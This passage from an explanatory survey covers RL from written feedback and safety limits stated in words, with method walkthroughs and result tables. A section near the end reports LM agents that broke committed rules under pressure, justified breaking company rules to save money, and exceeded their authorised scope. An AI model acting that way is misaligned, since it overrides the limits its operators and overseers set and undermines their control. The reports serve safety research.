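HELiX leaves the LM's weights unchanged. If an agent will face many similar tasks, its builder may want to use the comments to update the weights, so that the agent does better next time without any comments.

The usual way to train an LM by trial and error is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and every token in an answer gets the same credit, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average. If two of eight programs pass their tests, every token in those two gets +0.75 and every token in the other six gets −0.25, even though many of those tokens were fine. If all eight fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

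Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe a method called SDPO that gets a separate credit for each token from written feedback. It uses one model in two roles. The student sees only the question x. The teacher is the same model with the feedback f added to its prompt. The training goes like this:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The environment returns feedback, such as an error message and the input that caused it.
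3. The teacher goes through the student's answer token by token and computes how probable each possible next token is now that the feedback is known.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The credit for a token y at position t is

log [ π(y | x, f, answer so far) / π(y | x, answer so far) ]

In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The student model writes a range that ends at n + 1, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher gives most tokens in the answer about the same probability as the student did, so their credit is close to zero, but it gives the "+ 1" a lower probability. If the student had given that token a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.2, its credit is −1.5. The method takes little more compute than GRPO because the teacher generates no text.

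Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. SDPO reached 48.8 per cent and GRPO 41.2 per cent, and SDPO needed a quarter as many answers to match GRPO's final accuracy. The model received no feedback during the final test, but it had practised on the same 131 problems with half of the unit tests. The scores therefore measure how well it learned these problems, not how well it would solve new ones.

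The gain also doesn't come from error messages alone. If the student has solved a problem in one of its attempts, SDPO gives the teacher that solution too. Hübotter and colleagues compared different contents for the teacher's prompt after shorter training:

| What the teacher sees besides the question | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages | 39.9% |
| A correct solution by the student, if there is one | 42.6% |
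| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

With error messages alone, SDPO did no better than GRPO with a plain reward, though GRPO had trained a little longer. The messages became valuable when combined with a working solution. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt kept the teacher's output too close to that attempt.

SDPO depends on how well the model can use feedback in its prompt. It only slightly outperformed GRPO with small models, and did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The teacher's weights also have to change slowly. When the teacher always used the student's latest weights, training eventually broke down, and accuracy peaked at 36.1 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for a slowly changing teacher.

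Other groups have had less success with the same idea. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports a test on code for graphics processors, where self-distillation scored 26.3 per cent with execution feedback and 30.4 per cent without it. The three runs with feedback ranged from 19 to 36 per cent, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the version without feedback scored higher each time. The environment already gave a detailed reward, based partly on speed, so the feedback may have added little information. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026), the model often did better with feedback in its prompt, but training did not teach it to do as well without the feedback. It improved briefly, then fell back on stock patterns of reasoning and searching that had little to do with the question.

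### When the comments stop after training

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, start from a similar problem. A model that practises with a critic may only become good at revising, but users want a good first answer, and there may be no critic to give feedback on it.

In Song and colleagues' setup, a model answers, a larger language model writes a critique, and the first model answers again. One of their two methods for using this to improve the first answer is self-distillation, which trains the model to give the revised answer straight away, without the critique in its prompt. The credit for a revised answer is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. GRPO would instead subtract the average reward of the revised answers, which leaves no training signal when they are all correct. If 10 per cent of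 first answers and all revised answers are correct, each revised answer gets a credit of 1 − 1 = 0 under GRPO and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 under Song and colleagues' method.

An exact calculation would also weight each revised answer by how much less probable it is without the critique. This weight becomes unstable for long answers. If each of 500 tokens is 1 per cent less probable, the answer's weight falls to 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent. Song and colleagues leave the weight out, which biases the training slightly but worked better in their tests.

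The second method, feedback modelling, adds to the usual RL by training the model to predict the critique of its own answer. This helps most when success is rare. A model that solves one puzzle in a thousand earns about one reward per thousand attempts, but it gets a critique to predict after every failure.

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B and the critic was Qwen3-235B. The table shows the quality of first answers without any critique, measured as per cent correct for puzzles and maths and as a score out of 10 for writing. Feedback Descent improves a text through repeated comparisons, without changing the model's weights.

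| Task | Before training | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, with critique and revision | Feedback Descent | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 5.5 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 3.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 41.5 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
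| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.25 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (other writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 5.30 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Song and colleagues conclude that ordinary RL with critiques does little to improve the first answer. Most of their results support this, but in Binary Matrix this training raised the score from 12.5 to 95 per cent. Their own methods improve scores substantially in the puzzles and modestly in maths.

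To check whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each one with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect. Self-distillation then worked less well on the logic puzzles and in maths, so the content did help. But the critic was a much larger model than the learner, and some of the gain may come from knowledge it passed on about how to solve the problems, which a user without such a critic would not get.

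### Pooling failed attempts

Written feedback can also help an agent find its first success. GOLF, a method from Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, puts all the failed answers to a question into one prompt, with a critique of each. The same model then writes a new group of answers, which can combine, for example, a good opening from one failed attempt with a good ending from another.

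GOLF uses a revised answer only when the average reward for the first group of N answers falls below a threshold, which is 1/N by default. With right-or-wrong rewards, this means none of the answers was correct. GOLF then replaces one of the failures with a successful revision. In a group of eight, the revision gets a credit of +0.875 and the other answers get −0.125 each, whereas plain GRPO would have learned nothing from the eight failures. The model also trains on revising answers, which improves its later revisions.

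For chat and creative writing, Huang, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 7,500 user requests. Qwen3-235B wrote the scores and critiques during training, and GPT-4o judged the results. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.2 across the benchmarks with GOLF and 40.9 with the best alternative, a method that uses critiques of single answers. The difference was smaller with Qwen3-8B, 69.3 against 67.1.

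In the results, the Llama average includes a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 69.7, which looks wrong. The text reports a gain of 12.7 per cent over a baseline of about 43, which would give roughly 49. With that value, the average would still be the highest, at 46.7.

GOLF's main reported result is that it is about 2.2 times as sample-efficient as training on scores alone. On AlpacaEval, it reached the baseline's final level in 80 training steps instead of 180, and the ratios on two other chat benchmarks were similar. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.5. These ratios count training steps, but each GOLF step also generates a second group of answers as large as the first. Unless the baseline used larger groups to compensate, GOLF is only about 1.1 times as efficient for chat when measured by answers generated, and it saves no answers for code.

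On code, GOLF scored 47.7 per cent and SDPO 47.5, compared with about 44 for GRPO. Removing the critiques lowered GOLF's average by 18.9 per cent in chat but by only 4.9 per cent in maths. Removing the other failed attempts lowered the maths average more, by 6.6 per cent, even though the critic in maths was given the correct answer.

### How a better teacher can make a student worse

SDPO assumes that a student improves when it becomes more like a better teacher. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this can fail even if the teacher earns more reward on average. The reason is the way SDPO measures the distance between the two. Their proof uses three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The numbers below are one such case, with a small idealised update of each kind:

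| Action | Student | Teacher | Student after an SDPO-style update | Student after a DistIL-style update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent (reward 1) | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Mediocre (reward 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Bad (reward 0) | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Average reward | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The SDPO-style update multiplies each of the student's probabilities by a small power of the ratio between teacher and student, then rescales them to add up to 1. The teacher almost never picks the mediocre action, so the update sharply cuts that action's probability. Most of the freed probability goes to the bad action, which the student already picks more often than the excellent one. Agrawal and colleagues' method, DistIL, moves the student's probabilities a tenth of the way towards the teacher's, so the student's average reward also rises by a tenth of the gap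 between its average and the teacher's.

DistIL builds on DAgger, a classic method of imitation learning in which the learner acts and an expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. Here the expert is the model with feedback in its prompt, and it supplies probabilities for all tokens instead of one correct choice. The training minimises the cross-entropy

− Σ_y π_teacher(y) log π_student(y)

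at each position. One can estimate this from samples, so the expert could also be a person or a model whose probabilities are not public.

DistIL also adds later disagreement to the credit of earlier tokens. In SDPO, a token gets credit only for the disagreement at its own position, so a hopeless approach in a program's first line gets no penalty if the teacher's disagreement starts at the tenth line. In a two-step example by Agrawal and colleagues, training without DistIL's added term stays at an average reward of 1/3, and training with it reaches 2/5.

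With Qwen3-8B, DistIL averaged 76.1 per cent on science questions after five hours of training, compared with 73.0 for SDPO and 71.1 for GRPO. On programming problems, DistIL scored 48.2, SDPO 46.7 and GRPO 40.5. The maths experiment used 738 problems so hard that no attempt succeeded during GRPO training, which left the model unchanged. Training on these problems with DistIL raised Qwen3-4B from 50.3 to 55.3 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, while SDPO ended at 49.6.

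Only the programming test used written feedback from the environment. For science, the feedback was the student's own correct answers, and for maths it was the reference solution. The evidence that DistIL learns better from written feedback than SDPO is therefore a 1.5-point lead on 131 programming problems, or about two problems. The theoretical objection to SDPO is sound, but it concerns what can happen under idealised updates. SDPO's practical version adds safeguards, such as the slowly changing teacher and a more symmetric measure of distance.

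### Keeping the lesson as text

An agent can also learn from comments without training, by writing down the lesson and reading it next time. Reflexion (2023) has an LM reflect on a failed attempt and puts the reflection into the prompt for the next one. In *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) tried to replace even the value estimates of RL with text. An LM wrote an evaluation of each square on a 16-square grid, using descriptions of the moves and the neighbouring squares. Information about the goal spread by one square per round, as it does with numerical values. After four rounds, the evaluation of a corner three moves from the goal had settled.

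*GEPA* (2025) presents the strongest case for this approach. It has an LM read records of a few attempts, draw general rules from them and rewrite the instructions in the agent's prompt. Over six tasks, it beat GRPO by 6 per cent on average and by up to 20 per cent, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. A person can read the resulting prompt, delete a false rule and use the rest with another model.

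The lesson is useful only if the model can act on it. Feedback Descent, which also works only on text, did not improve Llama-3.1-8B at logic puzzles, while training raised its score to over 80 per cent. On stories, Feedback Descent scored 8.25 and clearly beat GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model can follow advice about style at once, but a description of how to solve a logic puzzle probably doesn't give it the skill. The text that helped with stories also seems to have been too specific, since the score for other kinds of writing fell below its starting level.

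Space in the prompt is limited too. Hübotter and colleagues let Qwen3-8B work on nine very hard programming problems for up to 2,750 attempts each. They compared independent attempts, attempts with all recent feedback in the prompt, and SDPO training on the single problem:

| Method | Chance of finding a solution |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, no feedback | 41.5% |
| Feedback kept in the prompt | 35.6% |
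| Feedback used to change the weights | 53.2% |

Keeping the feedback as text in the prompt worked worse than ignoring it. The prompt filled up after about 1,000 attempts, and the oldest feedback then dropped out. The model may also have made poor use of such a long list of errors. *GEPA* avoids this by condensing the records into rules. The experiment tested raw feedback without that step, so it is weak evidence about well-edited lessons.

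### Wrong comments and self-criticism

These methods differ in how much damage a false comment can do. SDPO and DistIL learn directly from the teacher's probabilities. If a comment marks a correct line as wrong and the teacher gives that line a lower probability as a result, training makes the line less probable, and no reward corrects the mistake. Hübotter and colleagues list misleading feedback as a limitation but don't test it. Their error messages come from running the program, so they are seldom false. Written opinions are less reliable, and the small models that Guo and colleagues tested moved towards suggested answers even when the source was useless.

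GOLF and Song and colleagues' self-distillation both score a revised answer before learning from it. If a false critique makes the answer worse, that answer gets low or negative credit, or GOLF leaves it out, so the agent wastes an attempt but doesn't learn the error. This protection requires a reward that is independent of the critic, such as one based on unit tests or a known answer. But in GOLF's chat experiments, the same LM produced both the scores and the critiques. If that LM is biased toward long answers, its critiques will recommend more length and its scores will then reward the longer answers.

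When no outside critic is available, a model can criticise its own attempts. Huang, Cheng and colleagues compared self-criticism with outside guidance on RefineBench, where a revised answer passes only if it meets every item on a checklist. Llama-3.1-8B passed 13.8 per cent of the time when it revised on its own and 31.8 per cent when it could see the checklist. After training with GOLF, these rates were 28.4 and 57.1 per cent. Some of the benefit of seeing the checklist is expected, since the answers are marked against it.

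Self-criticism can still help an agent interpret external feedback. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that when successes are rare, raw failure messages work poorly for self-distillation because they show that an attempt failed but not which decision was responsible. Having the teacher first explain the failure and write down what to remember recovered much of the lost performance, even without a correct solution to look at.

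Learning to predict an outside critic's feedback also improves a model's critiques of its own answers. Song and colleagues let models revise their answers for up to five rounds at test time, using only self-written critiques. Models trained with feedback modelling improved more than models trained by reward alone, but most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

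## Stating safety limits in words

A comment on an attempt comes after the mistake, which is too late if the mistake breaks a robot or injures someone. The agent's builder can instead state a limit beforehand, such as "never touch orange".

People who ask for a safe agent may want few violations while it learns, few violations once it has learned, or a guarantee of none at all. An agent told not to touch orange that does so 500 times in training and seldom afterwards is safe only in the second sense. A run without violations doesn't guarantee that there will be none later, since an agent that breaks the limit in 1 per cent of episodes still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 episodes without a violation. An agent can also avoid violations by staying still, so a count of violations means little unless the reward is also reported.

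### The price of a violation

Constrained RL keeps reward and cost separate. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. A common method combines them into one score:

J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. Training improves the policy using the current λ, then raises λ if the cost was above the limit and lowers it (but never below zero) if the cost was below.

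Suppose the limit is 1. Policy A earns 10 at a cost of 4, and policy B earns 7 at a cost of 1.

score of A = 10 − λ × (4 − 1) = 10 − 3λ

score of B = 7 − λ × (1 − 1) = 7

B becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 1. A fixed penalty of 2 would work here too, but if all rewards were ten times larger, the penalty would have to exceed 10. The multiplier adjusts to the right level automatically. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) add in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* that large fixed penalties can destabilise training or produce an agent that stays still.

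However, the multiplier λ rises only after violations. Suppose it starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 times the excess cost after every 20 episodes. With policy A the excess is 3, so λ goes to 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.2. By the time the agent switches to B, it has broken the limit 320 times. This method therefore improves safety more after learning than during it.

The limit also applies only to average cost. A policy with no violations in 99 episodes and 100 violations in the next has an average cost of 1, which is within the limit. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that limits on expected cost cannot certify individual actions as safe.

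If the limit is stated in words, a program has to interpret it and determine when the agent has broken it. Suppose this interpreter detects only a quarter of A's violations but detects B's single one. A then appears to commit one violation, so A scores 10 and B scores 7 at any multiplier. In general, if the interpreter detects a share q of the violations and raises no false alarms, a policy can commit d/q violations and still appear to be within the limit d. With a limit of 1, that is 1.1 violations at q = 0.9 and 4 at q = 0.25. Systematic errors do more damage, because an interpreter that misses every contact with one kind of hazard lets the agent learn to cross that hazard without penalty.

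### From a sentence to a cost

Take the sentence "Once you have touched purple, stay at least two squares away from orange." To turn it into a cost, the interpreter has to identify

1. the forbidden thing, which is orange, and where it is on the board;
2. the distance or count, which here is a distance of less than two squares;
3. any condition on order or time, which here is that the agent has already touched purple.

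The cost is 1 at every step where the agent has already touched purple and is less than two squares from orange, and 0 at every other step. Many sentences are less exact. "Keep two squares away" could allow or forbid a distance of exactly two, and the interpreter has to apply one of the two readings.

The type of limit determines what the agent has to keep track of:

| Limit | Example | What the agent has to track |
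|---|---|---|
| Simple ban | "Don't touch lava" | Where the lava is |
| Distance | "Stay more than two steps from water" | How far away the water is |
| Count | "You can cross lava up to five times" | Crossings so far |
| Order | "No water after grass" | Whether it has stepped on grass |
| Running total | "You have 20 health points; lava costs 3 and grass costs 2" | Points left |

For the last three, the agent needs to know what it did earlier as well as the current board, because its earlier actions can change the correct action on the same board.

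Yang and colleagues built HAZARD-WORLD to test agents on written safety limits involving count, distance and order. In the grid version, the agent collects a ball, a box and a key on a board with lava, water and grass, and sees only the area around it. Crowd workers wrote 984 limits for the grid and 2,381 for a simulated robot.

Yang and colleagues' agent, POLCO, has a separate interpreter network. It takes the sentence stating the limit as input, marks the forbidden squares in view and predicts how many violations the sentence allows. For limits that depend on the order of events, the interpreter also has a memory of earlier steps. The policy network receives the marked squares and a running count of violations. Yang and colleagues first trained the interpreter, using the true cost function and the experience of an agent that moved at random. They then trained the policy with costs from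 the interpreter alone.

The test used new boards, new sentences and changed rewards (the reward for the key, for example, went from +3 to −3). The agent received no cost signal from the environment. In the best cases across the grid and robot tests, POLCO earned 11 times as much reward as the alternatives, and the alternatives had 1.8 times as many violations. Yang and colleagues write that there is still a lot of room for improvement. On the grid, a single network that processed the text and the board together mostly failed to earn reward in the new tasks. POLCO probably did better because a change in rewards doesn't affect what its interpreter has learned.

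The test sentences were new, but they described the same limits as the training sentences. The results therefore show transfer to new wording and new rewards, not to new hazards. For training, someone must also write the true cost function in code, and the random agent has to break limits to provide examples.

### Costs inferred by language models

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, removed the need for a true cost function. Their method works like this:

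1. GPT-3.5 condenses the limit into a short, clear sentence.
2. A small LM turns that sentence into a vector.
3. A program describes the agent's latest step in words, using fixed templates, and the small LM turns the description into a vector too.
4. If the cosine similarity of the two vectors exceeds a threshold, the agent pays a cost of 1.

The policy learns from these costs with PPO and a multiplier. The small language model needed some fine-tuning on pairs of limits to learn which ones forbid the same thing. On one grid layout, fine-tuning raised the share of violations it recognised from 86.6 to 98.0 per cent, though about one in ten of the violations it flagged was still a false alarm.

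The condensing step also reduced violations. On a board filled with lava except for one winding path, the agent broke the limit 3.2 times per episode with this step and 6.8 times without it, and earned a similar reward either way. Asking GPT-3.5 directly whether the agent had broken the limit worked worst. GPT-4 did better, but still worse than the similarity method. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of what current LMs could do.

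In some tasks, agents with inferred costs had fewer violations than agents with the true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms made the first group more cautious.

The method still relies on someone who knows the environment, because the templates have to mention lava whenever the agent steps on it. Cosine similarity has the same weakness here as in language rewards. A sentence calling lava harmless might match "the agent stepped on lava" almost as well as a sentence forbidding it.

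### Limits that depend on the whole episode

Lou and colleagues' method checks one step at a time, so it can't distinguish a fifth crossing of lava from a sixth. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead compare the limit with everything the agent has done so far. One network turns the sequence of states and actions into a vector, and an LM turns the sentence stating the limit into another. Training uses sequences paired with limits they break, and moves the two vectors in each pair closer together. The agent receives a penalty of 1 when the similarity passes a threshold.

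The method also penalizes the agent for steps that lead towards a violation. Under the rule "After you touch lava, don't step on grass", the agent may touch lava, but doing so makes a violation possible. A second network learns to divide a predicted total penalty among the steps before the violation. In one example, it assigned a fairly high penalty to stepping on lava, then small, rising penalties as the agent approached the grass.

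Dong and colleagues tested this with over 200 limits on the grid from HAZARD-WORLD and on a robot navigation task. A violation ended the episode. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a violation, for three constrained training methods:

| Task and training method | True cost | Cost from text | Cost from text, no early charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO with multiplier | 61 | 28 | 56 |
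| Grid, CPPO-PID | 40 | 28 | 52 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58 | 48 | 43 |
| Robot, PPO with multiplier | 26 | 19 | 35 |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 35 | 11 | 29 |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 41 | 10 | 23 |

Plain PPO, which ignores the limits, violated them in 88 per cent of grid episodes and 32 per cent of robot episodes. On the grid, PPO with a multiplier earned almost the same reward with the text-based cost (2.70) as with the true one (2.71).

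A cost inferred from text can hardly be more accurate than the true cost, so its advantage comes mainly from timing. The true cost was applied only at the moment of violation, whereas the inferred cost could be applied earlier. Removing these early costs increased violations in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, FOCOPS on the grid, the reward fell by almost half. A hand-written cost that was also applied early might do just as well, but Dong and colleagues did not test one.

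Early penalties are risky because they apply to steps that the limit allows. Unlike potential-based rewards, they don't cancel out along a path, so they could keep the agent away from a good, safe route. Judging by the rewards, this seems to have done little harm here.

The networks recognised 98 per cent of violations, but about a fifth of their alarms were false. Dong and colleagues also used them without further training in LavaWall, a game where a wall of lava with one gap divides the board. A policy trained there on the inferred costs committed about as few violations as one trained on the true cost. The layout was new, but the original training had already included lava as a hazard.

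Sometimes nobody has written the limit down. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose learning it from examples of good and bad behaviour. They report fewer violations in a small text-based navigation task with moving danger zones, and none when they used the learned limits to fine-tune a small language model. This is a proof of concept, and doesn't guarantee that there will be no violations elsewhere.

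### Avoiding danger before contact

A driving simulator usually penalizes the agent only when the car hits something. A vision-language model might give an earlier warning by checking how well the view matches a sentence such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested this with CLIP, a pretrained vision-language model.

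One method uses two groups of sentences, one describing desirable scenes and the other dangerous ones. The desirable score adds a small bonus to the reward, and a gate reduces this bonus when the two scores are close. The method averages the danger score over a whole round of training and uses the average when updating the multiplier. The policy never receives the images, and the cost of a collision stays the same.

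MetaDrive is a driving simulator, and in the Bullet task a car has to reach a goal among obstacles. Tetteh and Fleming compared the full method against ordinary PPO with a multiplier. The limit was an average cost of 25 per episode, and they called an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100.

| Environment | Training runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
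| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% |

MetaDrive Hard has the densest traffic and the largest map. In nine of the ten pairs of runs there, the run with CLIP had fewer catastrophes, and the average reward improved too. But when Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of agents with the same settings, its catastrophe rate on Hard differed from the first set's by 8.2 percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. All test scenes came from the training pool.

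Part of the gain may come from the agent driving less. With CLIP, 28.6 per cent of the episodes on Hard had no cost but very little reward, compared with 5.2 per cent without it. The design of the bonus could contribute to this, because the gate measures how far apart the two scores are, not which is higher, so a clearly dangerous scene can also open it. In a separate check on Hard, the gate was almost fully open most of the time, and a bonus that hardly varies rewards the agent for each step, however it drives.

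The danger score had almost no effect. It changed the quantity used to update the multiplier by at most 0.005, while the gap between the actual cost and the limit was typically about 15. When Tetteh and Fleming recalculated the updates without the score, the multiplier changed by less than 0.0004 in every run. Giving the score a larger weight would not have produced early warnings either, because the score is averaged over a round of training, and the average is the same whether the score rises before a crash or after it.

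They then used FormulaOne, a simulated race track with barriers, to check whether any CLIP score rises before contact. They compared moments up to 40 steps before a contact with other moments. A signal with no predictive value would be higher before contact in 50 per cent of comparisons. The CLIP scores were higher in only 15 to 50 per cent, while the number of steps since the start, which contains no information about barriers, was higher in 51 to 61 per cent. The gate was fairly good at recognising contact that was already happening, so CLIP could detect collisions but not predict them.

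This result is slightly less negative than it sounds, because the score for desirable scenes fell, as it should when warning of danger. But the danger score also fell, when it should have risen. Treating a fall in the desirable score as a warning, after adjusting for differences between episodes, gives the right answer in 54 to 68 per cent of comparisons, only a little better than counting steps.

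FormulaOne also shows that a low cost can be misleading. In 1,000 test episodes, no agent completed even the first of seven stages, and the agents with the lowest costs had mostly just driven less. Whether the CLIP agents looked safer depended on the baseline. They had catastrophes in 8.0 per cent of episodes, compared with 2.5 per cent for a baseline with matching settings and 18.3 per cent for one with different settings. Tetteh and Fleming draw no conclusion about safety from these figures. They did not measure early warning on MetaDrive, so the cause of the improvement on Hard is unknown.

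An agent can learn to anticipate danger without CLIP. Constrained methods usually estimate the future safety violations expected from each state, so after enough collisions, the agent also treats the states just before a barrier as dangerous. A warning in words is supposed to teach the agent this without the collisions. To do so, the warning has to affect what the agent predicts, as it does in Colas and colleagues' planner, which simulates the next moves with the warning already among its rules.

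Another option is to train the agent in a model. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a learned world model to train robots that follow written instructions, which avoids risky practice in the real world. Training includes a cost for collisions, and a task counts as a safe success only if the robot finishes it without a collision. The safety limit is this fixed cost rather than a written sentence, and the robot would get no practice with dangers that the model leaves out.

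### Why understanding a limit is not obeying it

In the example with policies A and B, an agent can predict A's cost of 4 exactly and still choose A whenever λ is below 1. The interpreter supplies that information, but whether the agent obeys the limit depends on λ, the penalty per unit of cost. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a network that received the text of the limits but was trained only on reward often broke them.

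Lou and colleagues replaced the pretrained language model that encodes the limits with a small network trained only briefly on pairs of limits. The small network was useless for recognising violations, but a policy that used it still learned to obey the limits well when the true costs were available.

LM agents are often given their limits in a prompt, with no penalty specified for breaking them. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models firmly committed to a rule before every run, then broke it under pressure in 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of runs. At those rates, a model has a 77 to 96 per cent chance of breaking the rule at least once in 50 independent runs. The commitments didn't help predict which model would break the rule more often, because all three models made them every time.

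Agents fail to follow stated rules for different reasons. In the purchasing scenarios of *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents weighed company rules against saving money and openly justified breaking them. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that adding a decision rule for poker to the prompt didn't reliably make models follow it. One model often misapplied the rule, while another applied it properly but started from poor estimates of its chances.

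Prohibitions may be especially likely to fail. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in long conversations, models keep following instructions to do something but follow prohibitions less reliably. The test used arbitrary rules about formatting and style, so prohibitions learned in safety training may last longer.

Similar problems occur outside such tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that acted against an instruction during internal use. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that a later model tended to exceed its authorised scope in tests.

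### Limits enforced outside the learner

A builder who can't rely on the policy to obey a limit can put a check, called a shield or safety filter, between the policy and the environment. The filter predicts the result of each action the policy proposes and substitutes a safe action if the result would break the limit. On the grid board, a filter for "never touch orange" would block "up" whenever an orange square lies above the agent. It would work from the first step of training, however badly the policy behaves.

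Over many steps, a filter that blocks dangerous actions makes a large difference. If a trained policy has a 0.001 probability of touching orange at each step, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 steps. A perfect filter reduces this chance to zero. A filter that misses one dangerous action in a thousand reduces it to about 0.1 per cent, because the policy attempts only about one such action per 1,000 steps on average.

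*Physical AI* states that a shield's guarantee holds only if the model of the environment's behaviour is valid and the shield is enforced continuously. The model matters most for things that can't stop at once. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so the shield has to act at least that far from a barrier. A signal that appears only on contact, like the gate in Tetteh and Fleming's study, would come too late. The agent also needs a safe action left, and it may not have one on a square surrounded by moving enemies.

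People can set a safety filter's limits in words. Tetteh and Fleming cite 2024 work by Santos and colleagues in which language feedback updates a robot's representation of what is safe. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a mobile robot that accepts new limits at any time, such as "move slowly near the crib" or "do not go under tables". An LM converts each sentence into settings for the filter, a perception system locates the crib or table, and the filter checks the robot's movements. A person who sees the robot heading under a table can correct it immediately, without retraining.

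A safety filter can also learn to interpret the sentence that states a limit. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested one on a robot arm by steering the arm towards a forbidden object in one run and a harmless object in another. The filter treated the two differently, so it was not avoiding every object. The paper claims only that the filter enforces limits stated in words "to a meaningful extent".

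Neither kind of filter corrects errors in interpreting the sentence. If the LM interprets "near the crib" as within half a metre and the parent meant two metres, the filter will reliably enforce the wrong distance. Any guarantee covers only the limit as the program represents it, which may differ from what the speaker meant. A robot could reduce this risk by repeating the limit back in exact terms before applying it.

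| Form of the limit | Violations while learning | Violations after learning | Guarantee of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in an LM's prompt | Fewer, if the model obeys | Some, especially under pressure | No |
| Cost with a multiplier | Many, since they raise the price | Average near the limit, if the interpreter notices them | No |
| Practice in a world model | Few real ones | Depends on the accuracy of the model | No |
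| Actions blocked by a filter | None, under the conditions in the last column | The same, while the filter stays on | Only if the filter represents the limit correctly, sees the hazard, predicts correctly and has a safe action left |

Filters and costs work well together. *Physical AI* notes that constrained learning reduces the number of unsafe proposals, so a filter intervenes less often. An agent that trains with a filter but no cost for blocked actions has no reason to stop proposing them, and it could start touching orange once the filter is switched off.

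Blocking an action makes most sense when a single violation is unacceptable and the limit is easy to state exactly, as with a cliff edge. For "move slowly near the crib", a penalty may be better, because the robot may sometimes have to move quickly to avoid something worse. Because the agent never gets to try a blocked action, it can't discover that a ban is unnecessary, so someone else has to review the list of bans.

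## Testing whether the language helped

An agent that reads a warning and then breaks few limits may have been careful for other reasons. On Tetteh and Fleming's simulated race track, the CLIP agents looked safer or more dangerous depending on the baseline. To find out whether the words made a difference, an evaluator has to run the same agent several times and change only the text.

### Six conditions

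| Condition | What it shows when compared with correct text |
|---|---|
| Correct text | – |
| No text | Whether the text helps at all, for whatever reason |
| Shuffled text (each game gets another game's text) | Whether the content matters, or only the presence of some text |
| False text | How far the agent trusts the words, and how quickly experience corrects it |
| No text, but a strong exploration method | Whether a method without language would do as well |
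| The true rules | How much better the agent could do with perfect information |

Researchers can test an agent that learned to read during training in two ways. Removing the text from the trained agent's input shows whether the agent relies on it, but part of any drop in performance may come from the empty input, which the agent never saw in training. Training a second agent without text and comparing the two shows whether the text helped the first one learn. A pretrained LM has already seen many kinds of prompts, so for LM agents, leaving the text out of the prompt is usually enough.

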